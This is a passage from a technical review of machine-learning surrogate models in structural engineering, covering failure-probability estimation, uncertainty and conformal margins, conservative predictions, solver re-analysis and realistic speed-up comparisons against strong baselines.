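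Both examples are artificial, because g is exactly at the limit over a whole range of inputs. In an ordinary frame, only a few combinations of load and strength are very close to the limit. If a surrogate's error never exceeds δ, it can misclassify only the cases within δ of the limit, and their share usually approaches zero as δ does. But δ has to be very small when failure is rare. For the column with a failure probability of 0.00135, an error of at most 0.03 in the demand fraction can produce estimates anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0035.

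### Running the solver near the limit

Li and Xiu's remedy is to trust the surrogate only when its prediction is well away from the limit:

1. Draw a large number of random cases and run the surrogate on all of them.
2. If the predicted g is more than a distance γ from zero, accept the surrogate's verdict.
3. Otherwise, run the solver and use its verdict.

With the network that underpredicts by 3% and γ = 0.05, about 250 of 100,000 random cases have a predicted demand between 0.95 and 1.05. These include every case that the network misclassifies, so running the solver on them alone gives the same estimate as running it on all 100,000.

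In practice nobody knows the network's error this well. Li and Xiu prove that the error in the probability stays below ε if γ is larger than the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by √ε. This guarantee is weak for rare failures. With a root-mean-square error of 0.02 and an ε of 0.0001, γ would have to exceed 2, and practically every case would go to the solver. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) notes that the band stays narrow only if the surrogate's maximum error is small. The average error usually reported for networks is not enough to establish this.

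Li and Xiu also propose a version that does not need γ. It sorts the cases by their predicted distance from the limit, runs the solver on them in batches of 100, nearest first, and stops when a batch no longer changes the estimate. In one test with a million cases and a true probability of about 0.0036, an accurate polynomial needed only 300 solver runs to match full sampling. With a cruder polynomial, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the true probability, because the cases the polynomial misclassified were not the ones it placed nearest the limit.

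The method works with any surrogate. For example, *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* (2023) uses a neural operator, a network that takes a whole function as its input.

### Active learning for reliability

Active learning also runs the solver near the limit, but uses each result to improve the surrogate, which is usually Kriging. If μ is the predicted g for a case and σ its standard deviation, a common rule picks the case with the smallest

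U = |μ| / σ

The probability that the surrogate misclassifies a case is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A case with μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.02 has U = 5, so its classification is almost certainly right. A case with μ = 0.20 and σ = 0.15 is farther from the limit, but its U is 1.33 and it has a 9% chance of being misclassified, so the solver runs on it first.

*Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) compared 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, selection rule and stopping rule. Each combination was tested on 20 problems with 2 to 100 random inputs, nearly always 15 times per problem. Most of the problems were formulas, and two were finite-element models of trusses. No combination was best on every problem. The best overall used a version of Kriging with an added polynomial, the U selection rule, and subset simulation, which reaches a rare failure through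 a series of less rare events. Ordinary Kriging did poorly with 20 or more inputs, and all the methods did worse when failures were very rare.

For most problems, the median error in the reliability index β was below 1%. The failure probability is Φ(−β), so for the column above, where β is 3, a 1% error in β changes the failure probability by about 9%. When the benchmark ranked methods by their number of solver runs, it accepted errors of up to 5% in β. With a 5% error, β could come out as 3.15 instead of 3, which would make the calculated failure probability 40% too low.

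Stopping rules are a weak point too. In the benchmark, stopping once the estimate settled saved solver runs but could end the analysis too soon. Rules based on the surrogate's uncertainty are stricter, but they can miss a type of failure that no solver run has revealed.

*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) measured how unlearned failure modes affect the estimated failure probability. Some of the test problems had four separate failure modes, and Yeh counted a mode as unlearned if its estimated probability was less than half or more than twice the true value. In all 198 runs that ended with an unlearned mode, the estimated total failure probability was too low. Most of these runs used up their budget of solver calls, which at least warns the engineer. But in 17 runs the stopping rule accepted an estimate that was only 38% to 89% of the true probability.

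The size of the error depends on which failure mode is missing. In one of Yeh's problems, the most likely mode accounts for 38% of the failure probability and the least likely for 7%. A building frame has many more modes, because any column can buckle, any beam can yield and any storey can drift too far. Some methods track several limits at once, and *Active learning for structural reliability analysis with multiple limit state functions* (2023) applies one to an offshore wind turbine's support after a ship collision, with separate limits for failure and repair.

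How a program searches for the next case also affects which modes it finds. When the program added one case at a time, a gradient search over all possible inputs left a mode unlearned in 59 of 60 runs on three of the four-mode problems. Choosing from a large random sample of cases left a mode unlearned less often. On a problem with 100 inputs and a single mode, the typical error was about 1% when the program chose from a random sample and over 60% when it used a hybrid of swarm and gradient search.

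Yeh therefore recommends choosing from a random sample by default and, whatever the method, checking that the solver runs cover every failure mode. Random samples still need this check, since they produced 13 of the 17 wrongly accepted results. For a frame, an engineer can list the expected modes in advance and make sure that some solver runs lie close to the limit for each one, though this cannot reveal a mode that nobody expected.

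## Uncertainty estimates and out-of-range warnings

Most of the remedies in the last two sections depend on σ, an estimate of how wrong a single prediction may be. An ordinary network outputs only the prediction, such as a drift ratio of 0.0141, whether or not the frame resembles its training data. Researchers estimate σ in several ways, and each can fail to flag an unfamiliar design for a different reason.

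### Gaussian-process variance

Gaussian process regression, described in the section on training, calculates σ from the positions of the known solver runs:

σ² = σ₀²(1 − rᵀR⁻¹r)

Here σ₀ is the uncertainty far from any run, r lists the correlations between the new design and each known run, and R contains the correlations among the known runs. With only one run, the formula becomes σ² = σ₀²(1 − r²). If the correlation at distance d from that run is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), σ is 47% of σ₀ at d = ℓ/2, 80% at d = ℓ and 99% at d = 2ℓ.

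The solver's results affect σ only through σ₀ and ℓ, which the program fits to all the runs together. So σ is high where runs are sparse, but not necessarily where the response changes abruptly. If an arch snaps through between runs at 95 and 105 kN, σ can be small in that range even though the prediction is worst there.

The method suits problems with few design variables. For example, *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (2025) uses it to search for the best strut sizes. For larger problems, engineers can put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) does this. The distance d is then measured between the network's internal representations of two designs instead of between their dimensions.

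Measuring distance in the network's representation can miss an unfamiliar design. If a network trained on the beam archive from the section on distribution shift predicts sag from span alone, it represents a shallow 12-metre beam exactly as it represents the much stiffer 12-metre beam in the archive. The distance between the two is then zero, and σ is small no matter how wrong the prediction is.

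### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Its prediction is the average of the networks' predictions, and σ is their standard deviation. If five networks predict drift ratios of 0.0138, 0.0139, 0.0141, 0.0143 and 0.0144, the average is 0.0141 and σ is about 0.00025. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training by using one network and repeating the prediction perhaps 20 times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time.

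Both estimates are rough. A standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 35% when calculated from five networks and by about 16% when calculated from 20 dropout passes, according to the approximation that Tangsali and colleagues quote.

Networks can also make similar predictions that are all wrong. For example, five networks trained only on clamped beams, with no input describing the supports, will predict nearly the same wrong sag for a simply supported beam.

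The program should use each network's predictions to calculate the quantity that the building code limits, such as storey drift, and then take the spread of the results. If a network misplaces the floors above and below a storey by 1 mm in the same direction, the drift is still correct, but if the errors are in opposite directions, the drift is wrong by 2 mm. Adding up the uncertainties at separate points can't distinguish these cases. Tangsali and colleagues found that calculating a car's drag separately for each network gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large as treating the errors at different points as independent.

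### Distance from the training data

A program can also measure directly how far a new design lies from the training designs. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, used the distance to the 20 nearest training designs. They used held-out cases to set a limit on this distance and constrained their search so that it could not select a wing beyond the limit.

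Measuring how far a new input is from the training data works with any network, but a large distance doesn't always mean a large error. A network can be right about a linear frame well beyond its training loads. The distance also depends on how the engineer scales the inputs. Even if 300 of a frame's 312 member sizes hardly affect its drift, they can dominate the distance.

### Conformal prediction

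Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a stated probability of covering the true result. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains that it assumes nothing about the distribution of the data or the form of the surrogate. In its simplest version, the engineer:

1. Holds back n solver runs that play no part in training.
2. Calculates the size of the network's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
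3. For a coverage of 1 − α, takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 runs and 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.0006 and the network predicts a drift ratio of 0.0141, the interval runs from 0.0135 to 0.0147. The whole interval is below a limit of 0.015, so the frame passes. If the limit were inside the interval, the prediction would not be precise enough to show whether the frame passes. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model-Orchestrated Workflow* uses 95% margins in this way to find designs that need a solver run because they are near an injury limit.

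The rule works because the new case brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it ranks 95th or lower is 95%. The guarantee depends on this condition, which statisticians call exchangeability. The method also needs at least 19 runs for 95% coverage, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list and there is no finite margin.

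The 95% is an average in two senses. First, it is an average over possible sets of held-out runs, and a set that happens to have small errors gives too narrow a margin. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that the correction for sample size keeps the average coverage at or above the target. But with 99 runs, about one set in 40 gives coverage below 90%.

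Coverage is also averaged over designs. If 90% of frames are easy to predict and the margin covers 99% of them, it needs to cover only 59% of the rest to reach 95% overall. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared seven kinds of interval over 50 splits of its data and recommends checking coverage in separate ranges of predicted strength. One of its two remedies is to calculate a separate margin for each group. The other is to scale the margin to the expected error, which makes the intervals hardly any wider on average.

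### Why a design search breaks the guarantee

A 95% margin is less likely to cover a design chosen by a search than one picked at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames with the same true drift and independent normal errors of standard deviation s, a 95% margin of about 1.96s covers about 950 frames. The network understates the drift of about 25 frames by more than the margin, and a search for the lowest predicted drift almost certainly picks one of those. For a search over n frames, the chance that the margin covers the chosen frame is about 0.975ⁿ, which is 78% for 10 frames, 8% for 100 and practically zero for 1,000.

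Coverage falls less when the designs' true drifts differ. If those drifts have a standard deviation of 2s, coverage for the best of 1,000 frames is about 71%. This is still far below 95%, and the best frame is the one that somebody may build.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues studied this shift in protein design in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). They named it feedback covariate shift because the training data influence which designs the model has to predict. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), the shift should become more severe the harder one optimises. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each known case by the probability density with which the search would propose it, divided by its density in the training data. This suits a search that draws proposals at random from a known distribution, but an ordinary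 structural search returns a single frame, so every known frame would have a weight of zero.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes another repair, which calculates the margin only from cases that the same rule would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops this idea for several kinds of selection rule. For example, an engineer could use NeuralSizer to size 99 new building skeletons, run the solver on the resulting frames, and take the 95th smallest of NeuralSim's errors as the margin. The solver runs would take about 21 minutes at 13 seconds each. The margin would apply to NeuralSizer's design for another skeleton of the same kind, though a real building might not resemble the random skeletons.

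Coverage can also remain near its target when a search stays close to plentiful data. Fath Lipaei and colleagues had 150,000 simulations from a fast aerodynamic program, and their search used both the conservative end of each interval and the distance limit. They then ran the program on 20 selected wings at three speeds each. The intervals contained all 14 predicted quantities in 58 of the 60 cases (97%), close to the 95% target. In a test on wings outside the training range, coverage was 91%, even though the intervals accounted for distance from the data.

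### Measured calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as large, or as frequent, as it implies. Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, tested this on seven sets of finite-element results. The networks predicted whether a column would buckle, whether it would buckle to the left or right, or which parts of a block would crack. If a calibrated network gives each of 100 columns an 80% chance of buckling to the left, about 80 of them should do so. The researchers sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated

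calibration error = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |Fᵢ − Cᵢ|

where nᵢ of the N predictions are in group i, Fᵢ is the share that came true and Cᵢ is the average confidence.

Averaging ten networks reduced prediction error and calibration error on all seven datasets. Low prediction error did not reliably mean good calibration, since the correlation between the two was only 0.52 in the column stability tests. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant fitted to held-out data, gave inconsistent results. All the test cases came from the same range as the training data.

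Tangsali and colleagues also tested networks outside their training range. They trained on the airflow around 3,252 fastbacks (cars with sloping rears), then tested on other fastbacks, on notchbacks, which have fairly similar rears, and on estate cars, which have blunter ones. A separate crash study varied the thickness of 33 car parts and used 135 training runs. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the solver's result. "Rescaled" means the researchers multiplied each σ by a factor fitted to held-out cases from the training range.

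| Test | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastbacks, original σ | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Fastbacks, rescaled | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Estate cars, rescaled | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Crash, original σ | 83.1% | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Crash, rescaled | 93.3% | 98.1% | Not tested |

Without rescaling, about half of the results fell outside the dropout intervals. The Gaussian-process method did better mainly because it includes a second term, which the network learns from the size of its training errors. On the fastbacks, the part of σ that depends on distance was less than a tenth of the total.

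The crash figures cover only seven test runs, measured at 185 points in the front of the passenger compartment. The rescaled intervals are wide. For dropout, they average about ±63 mm, which could be too much to tell whether a footwell keeps its shape.

Good average coverage also hid the worst predictions. In two of the seven runs, the car's rebound dominated the motion. The Gaussian-process network's error in those runs was 3.5 times as large as in the other five, but its σ was no larger. With dropout, the error was 1.8 times as large and σ was slightly smaller. Both designs were within the range of thicknesses used in training, so a distance limit would probably have accepted them too.

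Rescaling failed badly in a third test, on the flow around two-dimensional wing sections. The networks were trained on angles between −2.5 and 12.5 degrees to the airflow, and the test went up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. The root-mean-square error was 4.7 times the rescaled σ for the Gaussian process and twice the rescaled σ for dropout. If the errors were normally distributed, a 95% interval would contain the true result about 33% of the time for the Gaussian process and 66% for dropout.

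### Which unfamiliar designs the methods detect

Tangsali and colleagues tested how well σ detects unfamiliar cases by calculating the chance that a random unfamiliar case has a higher σ than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. For notchbacks, the methods scored between 0.45 and 0.56, so they did not detect the change from fastbacks. This did little harm, because the pressure error was only 4% to 5% higher than on fastbacks. For estate cars, the ensemble scored 0.88, the Gaussian process 0.72 and dropout 0.65. On the wing sections, the distance part of the Gaussian process scored 0.91 and dropout 0.77.

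An ensemble or a Gaussian process can often flag a large change in the inputs, but a raised σ does not show how large the error is. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% and its σ by only 11%. Every method in both airflow tests had the same fault. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found, on several kinds of data, that uncertainty estimates get worse for every method as the inputs move further from the training data, and that ensembles degrade least.

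A conformal margin of fixed width is the same for every design, so it cannot flag one that is out of range. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) produces intervals that vary over a car's surface, but cautions that even these may lose their coverage on shapes far from the calibration data, for which it still recommends running the solver.

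None of these methods can detect a change that isn't included in the inputs, such as a different type of support, because σ, the distance and the margin all stay the same.

### Broken physical laws as a warning

A prediction that violates a known physical law must be wrong somewhere. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, from January 2026, uses the size of the violation as a measure of uncertainty. Its examples, from electromagnetics, are frequency-selective surfaces, which are patterned metal sheets that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Continuity of the field requires T = 1 + R, where T and R are complex numbers representing the transmitted and reflected waves. The network predicts T and R separately, and the program adds up the mismatches in the real and imaginary parts to get the uncertainty estimate.

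On 1,000 test designs, the rank correlation between this mismatch and the network's true error was 0.53 to 0.75, depending on the output. An ensemble of ten networks scored 0.54 to 0.75, so the physical check worked about as well as the ensemble but needed only one network.

For surfaces that block a band of frequencies, an ordinary search with the network met the target in 10% of runs. A search that combined the physical check with one solver run per round succeeded in 45% of runs, and the same search with the ensemble in place of the check succeeded in 52%. A search that used the solver throughout succeeded in 79%. The abstract's "over 50%" therefore matches the result for the ensemble, not the physical check. The search with the physical check was faster, taking 158 seconds compared with 444 for the ensemble and 1,419 for the solver. In a structure, the corresponding check is the residual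 in the equations of equilibrium.

### Predictions that err on the safe side

When only one direction of error is dangerous, an engineer can shift every prediction in the safe direction. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) proposes this for a network that predicts an aircraft's braking distance. Underestimating the distance could send the aircraft off the runway, so the method finds the largest underestimate on a set of held-out cases and adds that amount to every later prediction.

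Ducoffe (2022), *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, reports Airbus results on 181,000 held-out cases. The networks underestimated braking distance in 53% to 55% of cases before their predictions were shifted upward, and in at most one case in 100,000 afterwards. The proven limit was four in 10,000. The shift raised the average squared error from about 5 to between 94 and 142, making a typical error four to five times as large. The network with the lowest error after the shift was trained with a loss that included the expected shift.

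This guarantee also covers only random cases from the same distribution, so it doesn't hold for designs found by a search. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) gives a stricter method that covers every case, provided that the result never falls when an input rises. If the solver is run at each point of a grid of inputs, the result at the corner of a cell where every input is highest is then an upper limit for the whole cell. In an industrial example that Ducoffe reports, the method raised the root-mean-square error from 3.3 to 446. Building frames seldom meet the condition, because a stiffer member can attract more force.

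A safety margin adds material to a structure. The amount cannot be worked out from Ducoffe's figures, but simple scaling gives an estimate. If the drift limit governs a frame, adding 10% to every predicted drift means that the frame must be 10% stiffer. When a steel section is enlarged in proportion, its bending stiffness increases with the square of its area, so the frame needs about 5% more steel. If bending strength governs, a 10% margin on the stress requires about 7% more steel, and a bar in pure tension requires 10% more. For comparison, NeuralSizer's frame was 8% lighter than the engineer's.

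Engineers therefore try to keep the margin small. In *Designing conservative surrogates with cross validation*, Viana (2010) describes work with Picheny and Haftka that repeatedly holds back some of the training data and sets the margin from the model's errors on it. This requires no extra solver runs. *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method* (2024) adds a bias to the training data, and warns that too large a bias takes the model far from the real constraint. *Conservative Surrogate Model Using Weighted Kriging Variance* widens the margin only where solver runs are sparse, and reports better results than with a constant margin. That saves steel where the data are dense, but it would not have covered the large errors in the two rebound crashes, because those designs lay inside the sampled range.

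## Checking a design with the solver, and the time that is saved

An engineer can screen thousands of designs with a learned simulator, then run the solver on the few that look best. This second step, called re-analysis, replaces the learned simulator's predictions for those few designs with the solver's results.

### What re-analysis settles

In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, one solver run would show that the selected frame's drift ratio is 0.0155, not 0.0140, so the frame fails the limit. In an ordinary search, the engineer can re-analyse the 20 lightest candidates with the solver and keep the lightest one that passes. Choosing among solver results does not bring back the selection bias described under design search, because those results contain no network error.

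Each result applies only to the design, load cases and solver model used in that run. If the engineer thickens a column, the forces change and the frame needs another run. An analysis of earthquake loads alone does not show whether a floor beam can carry a crowd. In a linear analysis there is little reason to leave load cases out, because most of the work goes into factorising the stiffness matrix K, and the solver can reuse the factors for every load. Re-analysis also repeats any mistake in the model, so a second run on Sleipner A's coarse mesh would have given the same wrong shear force.

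Re-analysis also does not recover good designs that the network rejected. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 3%, a valid frame with a true drift ratio of 0.0147 has about a one in four chance of being predicted to exceed the limit of 0.015. The lightest valid frames tend to be close to the limit, so these errors often remove the best designs.

The engineer could run the solver on a random sample of rejected designs. If all 100 designs in a sample fail, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rejected designs would pass. But in a search over 100,000 designs, 3% could still be nearly 3,000 valid frames. Re-analysing the light designs that were narrowly rejected is usually more useful, and the margins from the previous section can help to pick them.

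### The residual

A program can also check a prediction without solving the equations again. If û is the predicted displacement, the residual is

r = f − Kû

Each entry of r is the force imbalance at one node in one direction. The solver's exact answer would make every entry zero.

Calculating the residual r takes one multiplication by K, which is quick because most entries of K are zero. Solving for the displacements takes much longer. *FEVessel* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict how pressure vessels deform, and compared several solvers on 500 test vessels. The conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step, started from zero and needed 829 steps on average to reduce the imbalance to 0.1% of the load. Each step includes one multiplication by K, so calculating r takes roughly a thousandth as long as that solve. Better solvers need far fewer steps,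 though each step takes longer. The program has to assemble K both to calculate r and to solve for the displacements.

### Two springs in series

A small residual does not always mean a small error. Suppose a stiff spring of 1,000 N/mm connects a wall to a joint, and a soft spring of 1 N/mm connects the joint to a free tip. A force of 10 N pulls on the tip. Both springs carry 10 N, so the joint moves by 0.01 mm and the tip by 10.01 mm.

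Prediction A makes both displacements 0.01 mm too large. Prediction B gets the joint right but makes the tip displacement 1 mm too large.

| | Correct | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint displacement | 0.01 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.01 mm |
| Tip displacement | 10.01 mm | 10.02 mm | 11.01 mm |
| Force in the stiff spring | 10 N | 20 N | 10 N |
| Force in the soft spring | 10 N | 10 N | 11 N |
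| Largest imbalance | 0 | 10 N | 1 N |

The tip error in prediction A is only 0.1%, but the force in the stiff spring doubles. That spring pulls the joint back with 20 N while the soft spring pulls it forward with 10 N, leaving an imbalance of 10 N. In prediction B the tip error is 100 times as large, but the imbalance is only 1 N at the tip and 1 N at the joint.

So the residual is a poor measure of displacement error. An imbalance of 1 N at the joint alone corresponds to an error of 0.001 mm in both displacements, while 1 N at the tip alone corresponds to an error of about 1 mm at the tip. In this example the residual is a better guide to force error. But if the engineer has to limit the movement of the tip, prediction B is worse despite its smaller residual.

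The energy error eᵀKe, which gave much better peak stresses in the section on peak stress, is 0.1 N·mm for prediction A and 1 N·mm for prediction B. B is therefore worse by this measure, even though A doubles one of the forces. No single measure covers every check, so an engineer should test a network on the quantities the building code limits.

An engineer can also read the residual r as a set of imaginary extra loads. Any predicted displacement û is the exact answer for the loads Kû, which differ from the real loads by r. Prediction A, for example, would be correct if someone pulled on the joint with an extra 10 N. The engineer can compare these imaginary loads with the real ones and see where they act.

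To turn a residual into a displacement error, the solver must solve Ke = r for the correction e. Adding e to the network's prediction gives the solver's answer, so the prediction is a starting point for an ordinary analysis.

### Predictions as starting points

Sun and colleagues used their network in this way. Its predictions left an average imbalance of 2.1% of the load, compared with 100% for a start from zero displacement. The table shows the average number of steps needed to reduce the imbalance to 0.1%. The multigrid method speeds up the solution by also working on coarser versions of the equations.

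| Solver | Steps from zero | Steps from the prediction | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | 829 | 249 | 3.9 times |
| Multigrid | 195 | 17.6 | 9.2 times |
| Conjugate gradient combined with multigrid | 19.9 | 5.3 | 1.55 times |

The combined solver gains least because it needs few steps anyway, and the prediction does not shorten the time it takes to set up the coarser equations. The advantage also shrinks when the solution must be more accurate, because the prediction saves a fixed amount of work at the start and the remaining steps take as long as before. At a tolerance of 0.01%, the plain conjugate gradient method was only 2% faster with the prediction than without it.

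Using a network's prediction as the starting point can save more time in nonlinear problems, where solvers commonly use Newton's method. At each step the solver calculates the current stiffness and the imbalance between the load and the internal force, solves for a correction and adds it to the displacement. For example, a spring that stiffens as it stretches might need a force of 2u + u³ newtons for a stretch of u mm. Under a load of 12 N the correct stretch is 2 mm. Starting from zero, Newton's method gives 6, 4.04, 2.82, 2.20, 2.02 and 2.0001 mm. If it starts from a network's prediction of 2.2 mm, which is 10% too much, it reaches 2.0001 mm in two steps instead of six.

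In a large model, a bad starting guess can prevent Newton's method from converging at all, which is one reason solvers apply the load in increments. *Neural-Initialized Newton* (Taghikhani, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) instead applied the full load at once, starting from a neural network's prediction. For a rubber-like, cross-shaped part with two holes, this was about five times faster on average over three test loads. For a part with a complicated internal lattice, it reduced the average number of iterations from about 60 to 5. The results essentially matched the ordinary solver's, and the Newton steps corrected the network's stress errors around corners and holes.

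*WINO* (2026) reports a similar gain for rubber-like solids, where the average time fell from 2.44 to 0.47 seconds. In *Learning features from Newton's algorithm*, Vallot, De Vuyst and colleagues (2026) build the starting point from a database of earlier solutions and the steps that led to them, instead of using a neural network. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (2026) explains that networks trained for a short time tend to capture the smooth, large-scale part of a solution, which leaves the finer detail for the solver.

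Skipping the load increments is not always safe. Once steel has yielded, its stress depends on the order in which the loads were applied, so the solver has to apply them in that order. Taghikhani and colleagues tested only problems where the loading order does not affect the result. A shallow arch can also have two equilibrium positions under the same load, one before it snaps through and one after. Newton's method may converge to whichever is closer to the prediction, and the residual will be practically zero at either one.

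A network can also return a prediction when the solver cannot run. Sun and colleagues deliberately damaged between 1% and 75% of the elements in their meshes, and the solver failed every time. The network's average displacement error was between 1.5% and 3.7%, measured against the solver's results on the undamaged meshes. An engineer on a real project would not have those results, and would have to repair the mesh before re-analysing the design with the solver.

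### Learned parts inside a conventional analysis

Another group of methods uses a network for only one step of the analysis. The program divides the structure into blocks of many small elements. For each block, it computes a matrix N that gives the displacements inside the block from those of its corners. It then solves the equilibrium equations for the corner displacements alone and uses N to recover the displacements inside each block.

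Calculating N for thousands of different blocks is slow, so a network predicts it from how material is distributed in each block. The conventional equations handle the loads, the supports and the overall shape of the structure, so the network does not take these as inputs. A new load case therefore does not fall outside the training range, but a new kind of block can. Researchers call this approach problem-independent machine learning.

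Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIML-OFEM*, trained such a network on 19,000 small blocks with random stiffnesses. They let neighbouring blocks overlap, so that the edges do not have to stay straight between the corners. They then analysed a plate with irregular holes, fixed at one end and divided into 3.2 million elements:

| Method | Time | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finite-element analysis | 39.9 s | Reference |
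| Blocks with straight edges, with a network | 11.1 s | 2.0% |
| Overlapping blocks, with a network | 12.1 s | 0.66% |
| Overlapping blocks, without a network | 146.8 s | 0.46% |

The network made the overlapping-block method 12 times faster, but the method was then only 3.3 times faster than ordinary analysis. Without the network, it would have been slower than ordinary analysis. The overlapping-block times include a few final conjugate gradient steps on the full equations, which took one or two seconds and reduced the remaining imbalance.

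In another test, every element of a plate had a random stiffness. The average error rose to 6.9%, although the training blocks were random in the same way. The plates with holes are easier partly because most of their blocks are solid, and the program uses a precalculated N for those. The program analyzed the random plate in 5.8 seconds, compared with 13.8 seconds for ordinary analysis.

A finer mesh normally makes a finite-element result more accurate, but an error in the network can prevent this. *Convergence and error analysis of problem-independent machine learning (PIML) with linear completeness* (Tan, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a proven upper limit on the total error when the network reproduces only rigid movements of a block exactly. One term in that limit does not necessarily shrink as the mesh gets finer. As the blocks get smaller, each one comes closer to being stretched or sheared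 uniformly. If the network gets uniform stretching wrong by 1%, it makes the same mistake in every block, however small. Tan and colleagues adjust the predicted matrix so that it reproduces uniform stretching and shearing exactly, and prove that the error then falls as the mesh gets finer.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (November 2026), in *Problem-Independent Machine Learning (PIML) with Residual-Corrected Substructures for Thermoelastic Topology Optimization*, extend the approach to structures that expand as they heat up. They show why an accurate stiffness does not guarantee accurate thermal forces. Near equilibrium, the error in a block's stiffness depends on the square of the error in its predicted displacement pattern, but the error in the thermal force can be proportional to the displacement error itself. For example, a 1% error in the pattern might change the stiffness by roughly 0.01% and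 the thermal force by roughly 1%. They therefore use a network only for the heat flow, and calculate the mechanical response from equilibrium.

The method was tested on eight three-dimensional design problems with more than a million elements each. For heat flow alone, the final designs were within 0.3% of those from ordinary finite-element analysis. For heat and mechanics together, they were within 0.027% of designs from an exact block method that also assumed simple displacements along the block edges. Because both methods made that assumption, the 0.027% excludes any error it causes, and that error may be larger. In the two-dimensional plate with holes, the straight-edged blocks had a displacement error of 2.0%.

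The speed-up also depends on the comparison. With the new method, complete optimisations of heat and mechanics together were about five times faster than with the exact block method. In a separate test of the main calculations in each round, the new method was 186 times faster than ordinary finite-element analysis and used 94% less memory. Much of the larger gain probably comes from dividing the structure into blocks, which engineers can do without a network. The memory saving allowed a laptop to optimise a plate with 30.8 million elements in about an hour.

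### Eighteen hours or fifteen days

Speed-up figures often leave out the preparation. In *Learning to simulate and design for structural engineering*, Chang and Cheng report that NeuralSim is 1,900 times faster than the solver, Robot. This figure compares one prediction with one solver run of 13 seconds. The engineer is more likely to care about the time needed to design a building. The next table estimates it for the first building, using a genetic algorithm that scores 100 designs in each of 1,000 generations:

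| Step | With NeuralSim | With Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 solver runs for the training data | 14.4 hours | None |
| Training | 3.5 hours | None |
| Scoring 100,000 designs | 0.5 hours | 361 hours |
| Re-analysing the best 20 designs | 4 minutes | None |
| Total | 18.5 hours | 361 hours, or 15 days |

NeuralSim is therefore about 20 times faster for the first building. If the engineer can reuse the network, the saving grows, reaching a factor of about 150 for ten buildings within the training range. With more buildings, the factor would level off at about 630, because the genetic algorithm and the re-analysis take time for each one.

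The time saved depends on how many designs the search has to score. Robot could analyse about 5,000 designs in 18.5 hours, so a search that needs fewer than that would finish sooner without the network. An engineer might get below 5,000 by giving whole groups of members the same section. The network saves more time on larger buildings. For the 622-member building, the search is 43 times faster with the network than with Robot alone, which would take about 33 days.

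Running several solvers at once reduces the advantage. With ten copies of Robot, the training data would take 1.4 hours and the direct search 36 hours. Training the network would still take 3.5 hours, so the factor for the first building would fall to about 7. These totals exclude the engineers' time and any failed training runs.

Using NeuralSizer instead of the genetic algorithm adds 2.5 hours of training. Once it is trained, checking one of its frames in Robot takes about 1,300 times as long as designing it, so nearly all the computing time for later buildings goes into the check.

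### Weak baselines

A speed-up also depends on the baseline, the conventional method it is measured against. The best evidence comes from fluid mechanics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that reported beating a conventional method on equations related to fluid flow, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

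They propose two rules for a fair comparison:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can also run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer.
2. Use an efficient conventional method for the problem.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers, using stronger baselines. In seven of them, the conventional method did better than the network. One widely cited network had appeared 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid, but was only 7 times faster than a more suitable method on a 7 × 7 grid. Another had appeared 24 times faster than its original baseline, but was 10 times slower than the stronger one.

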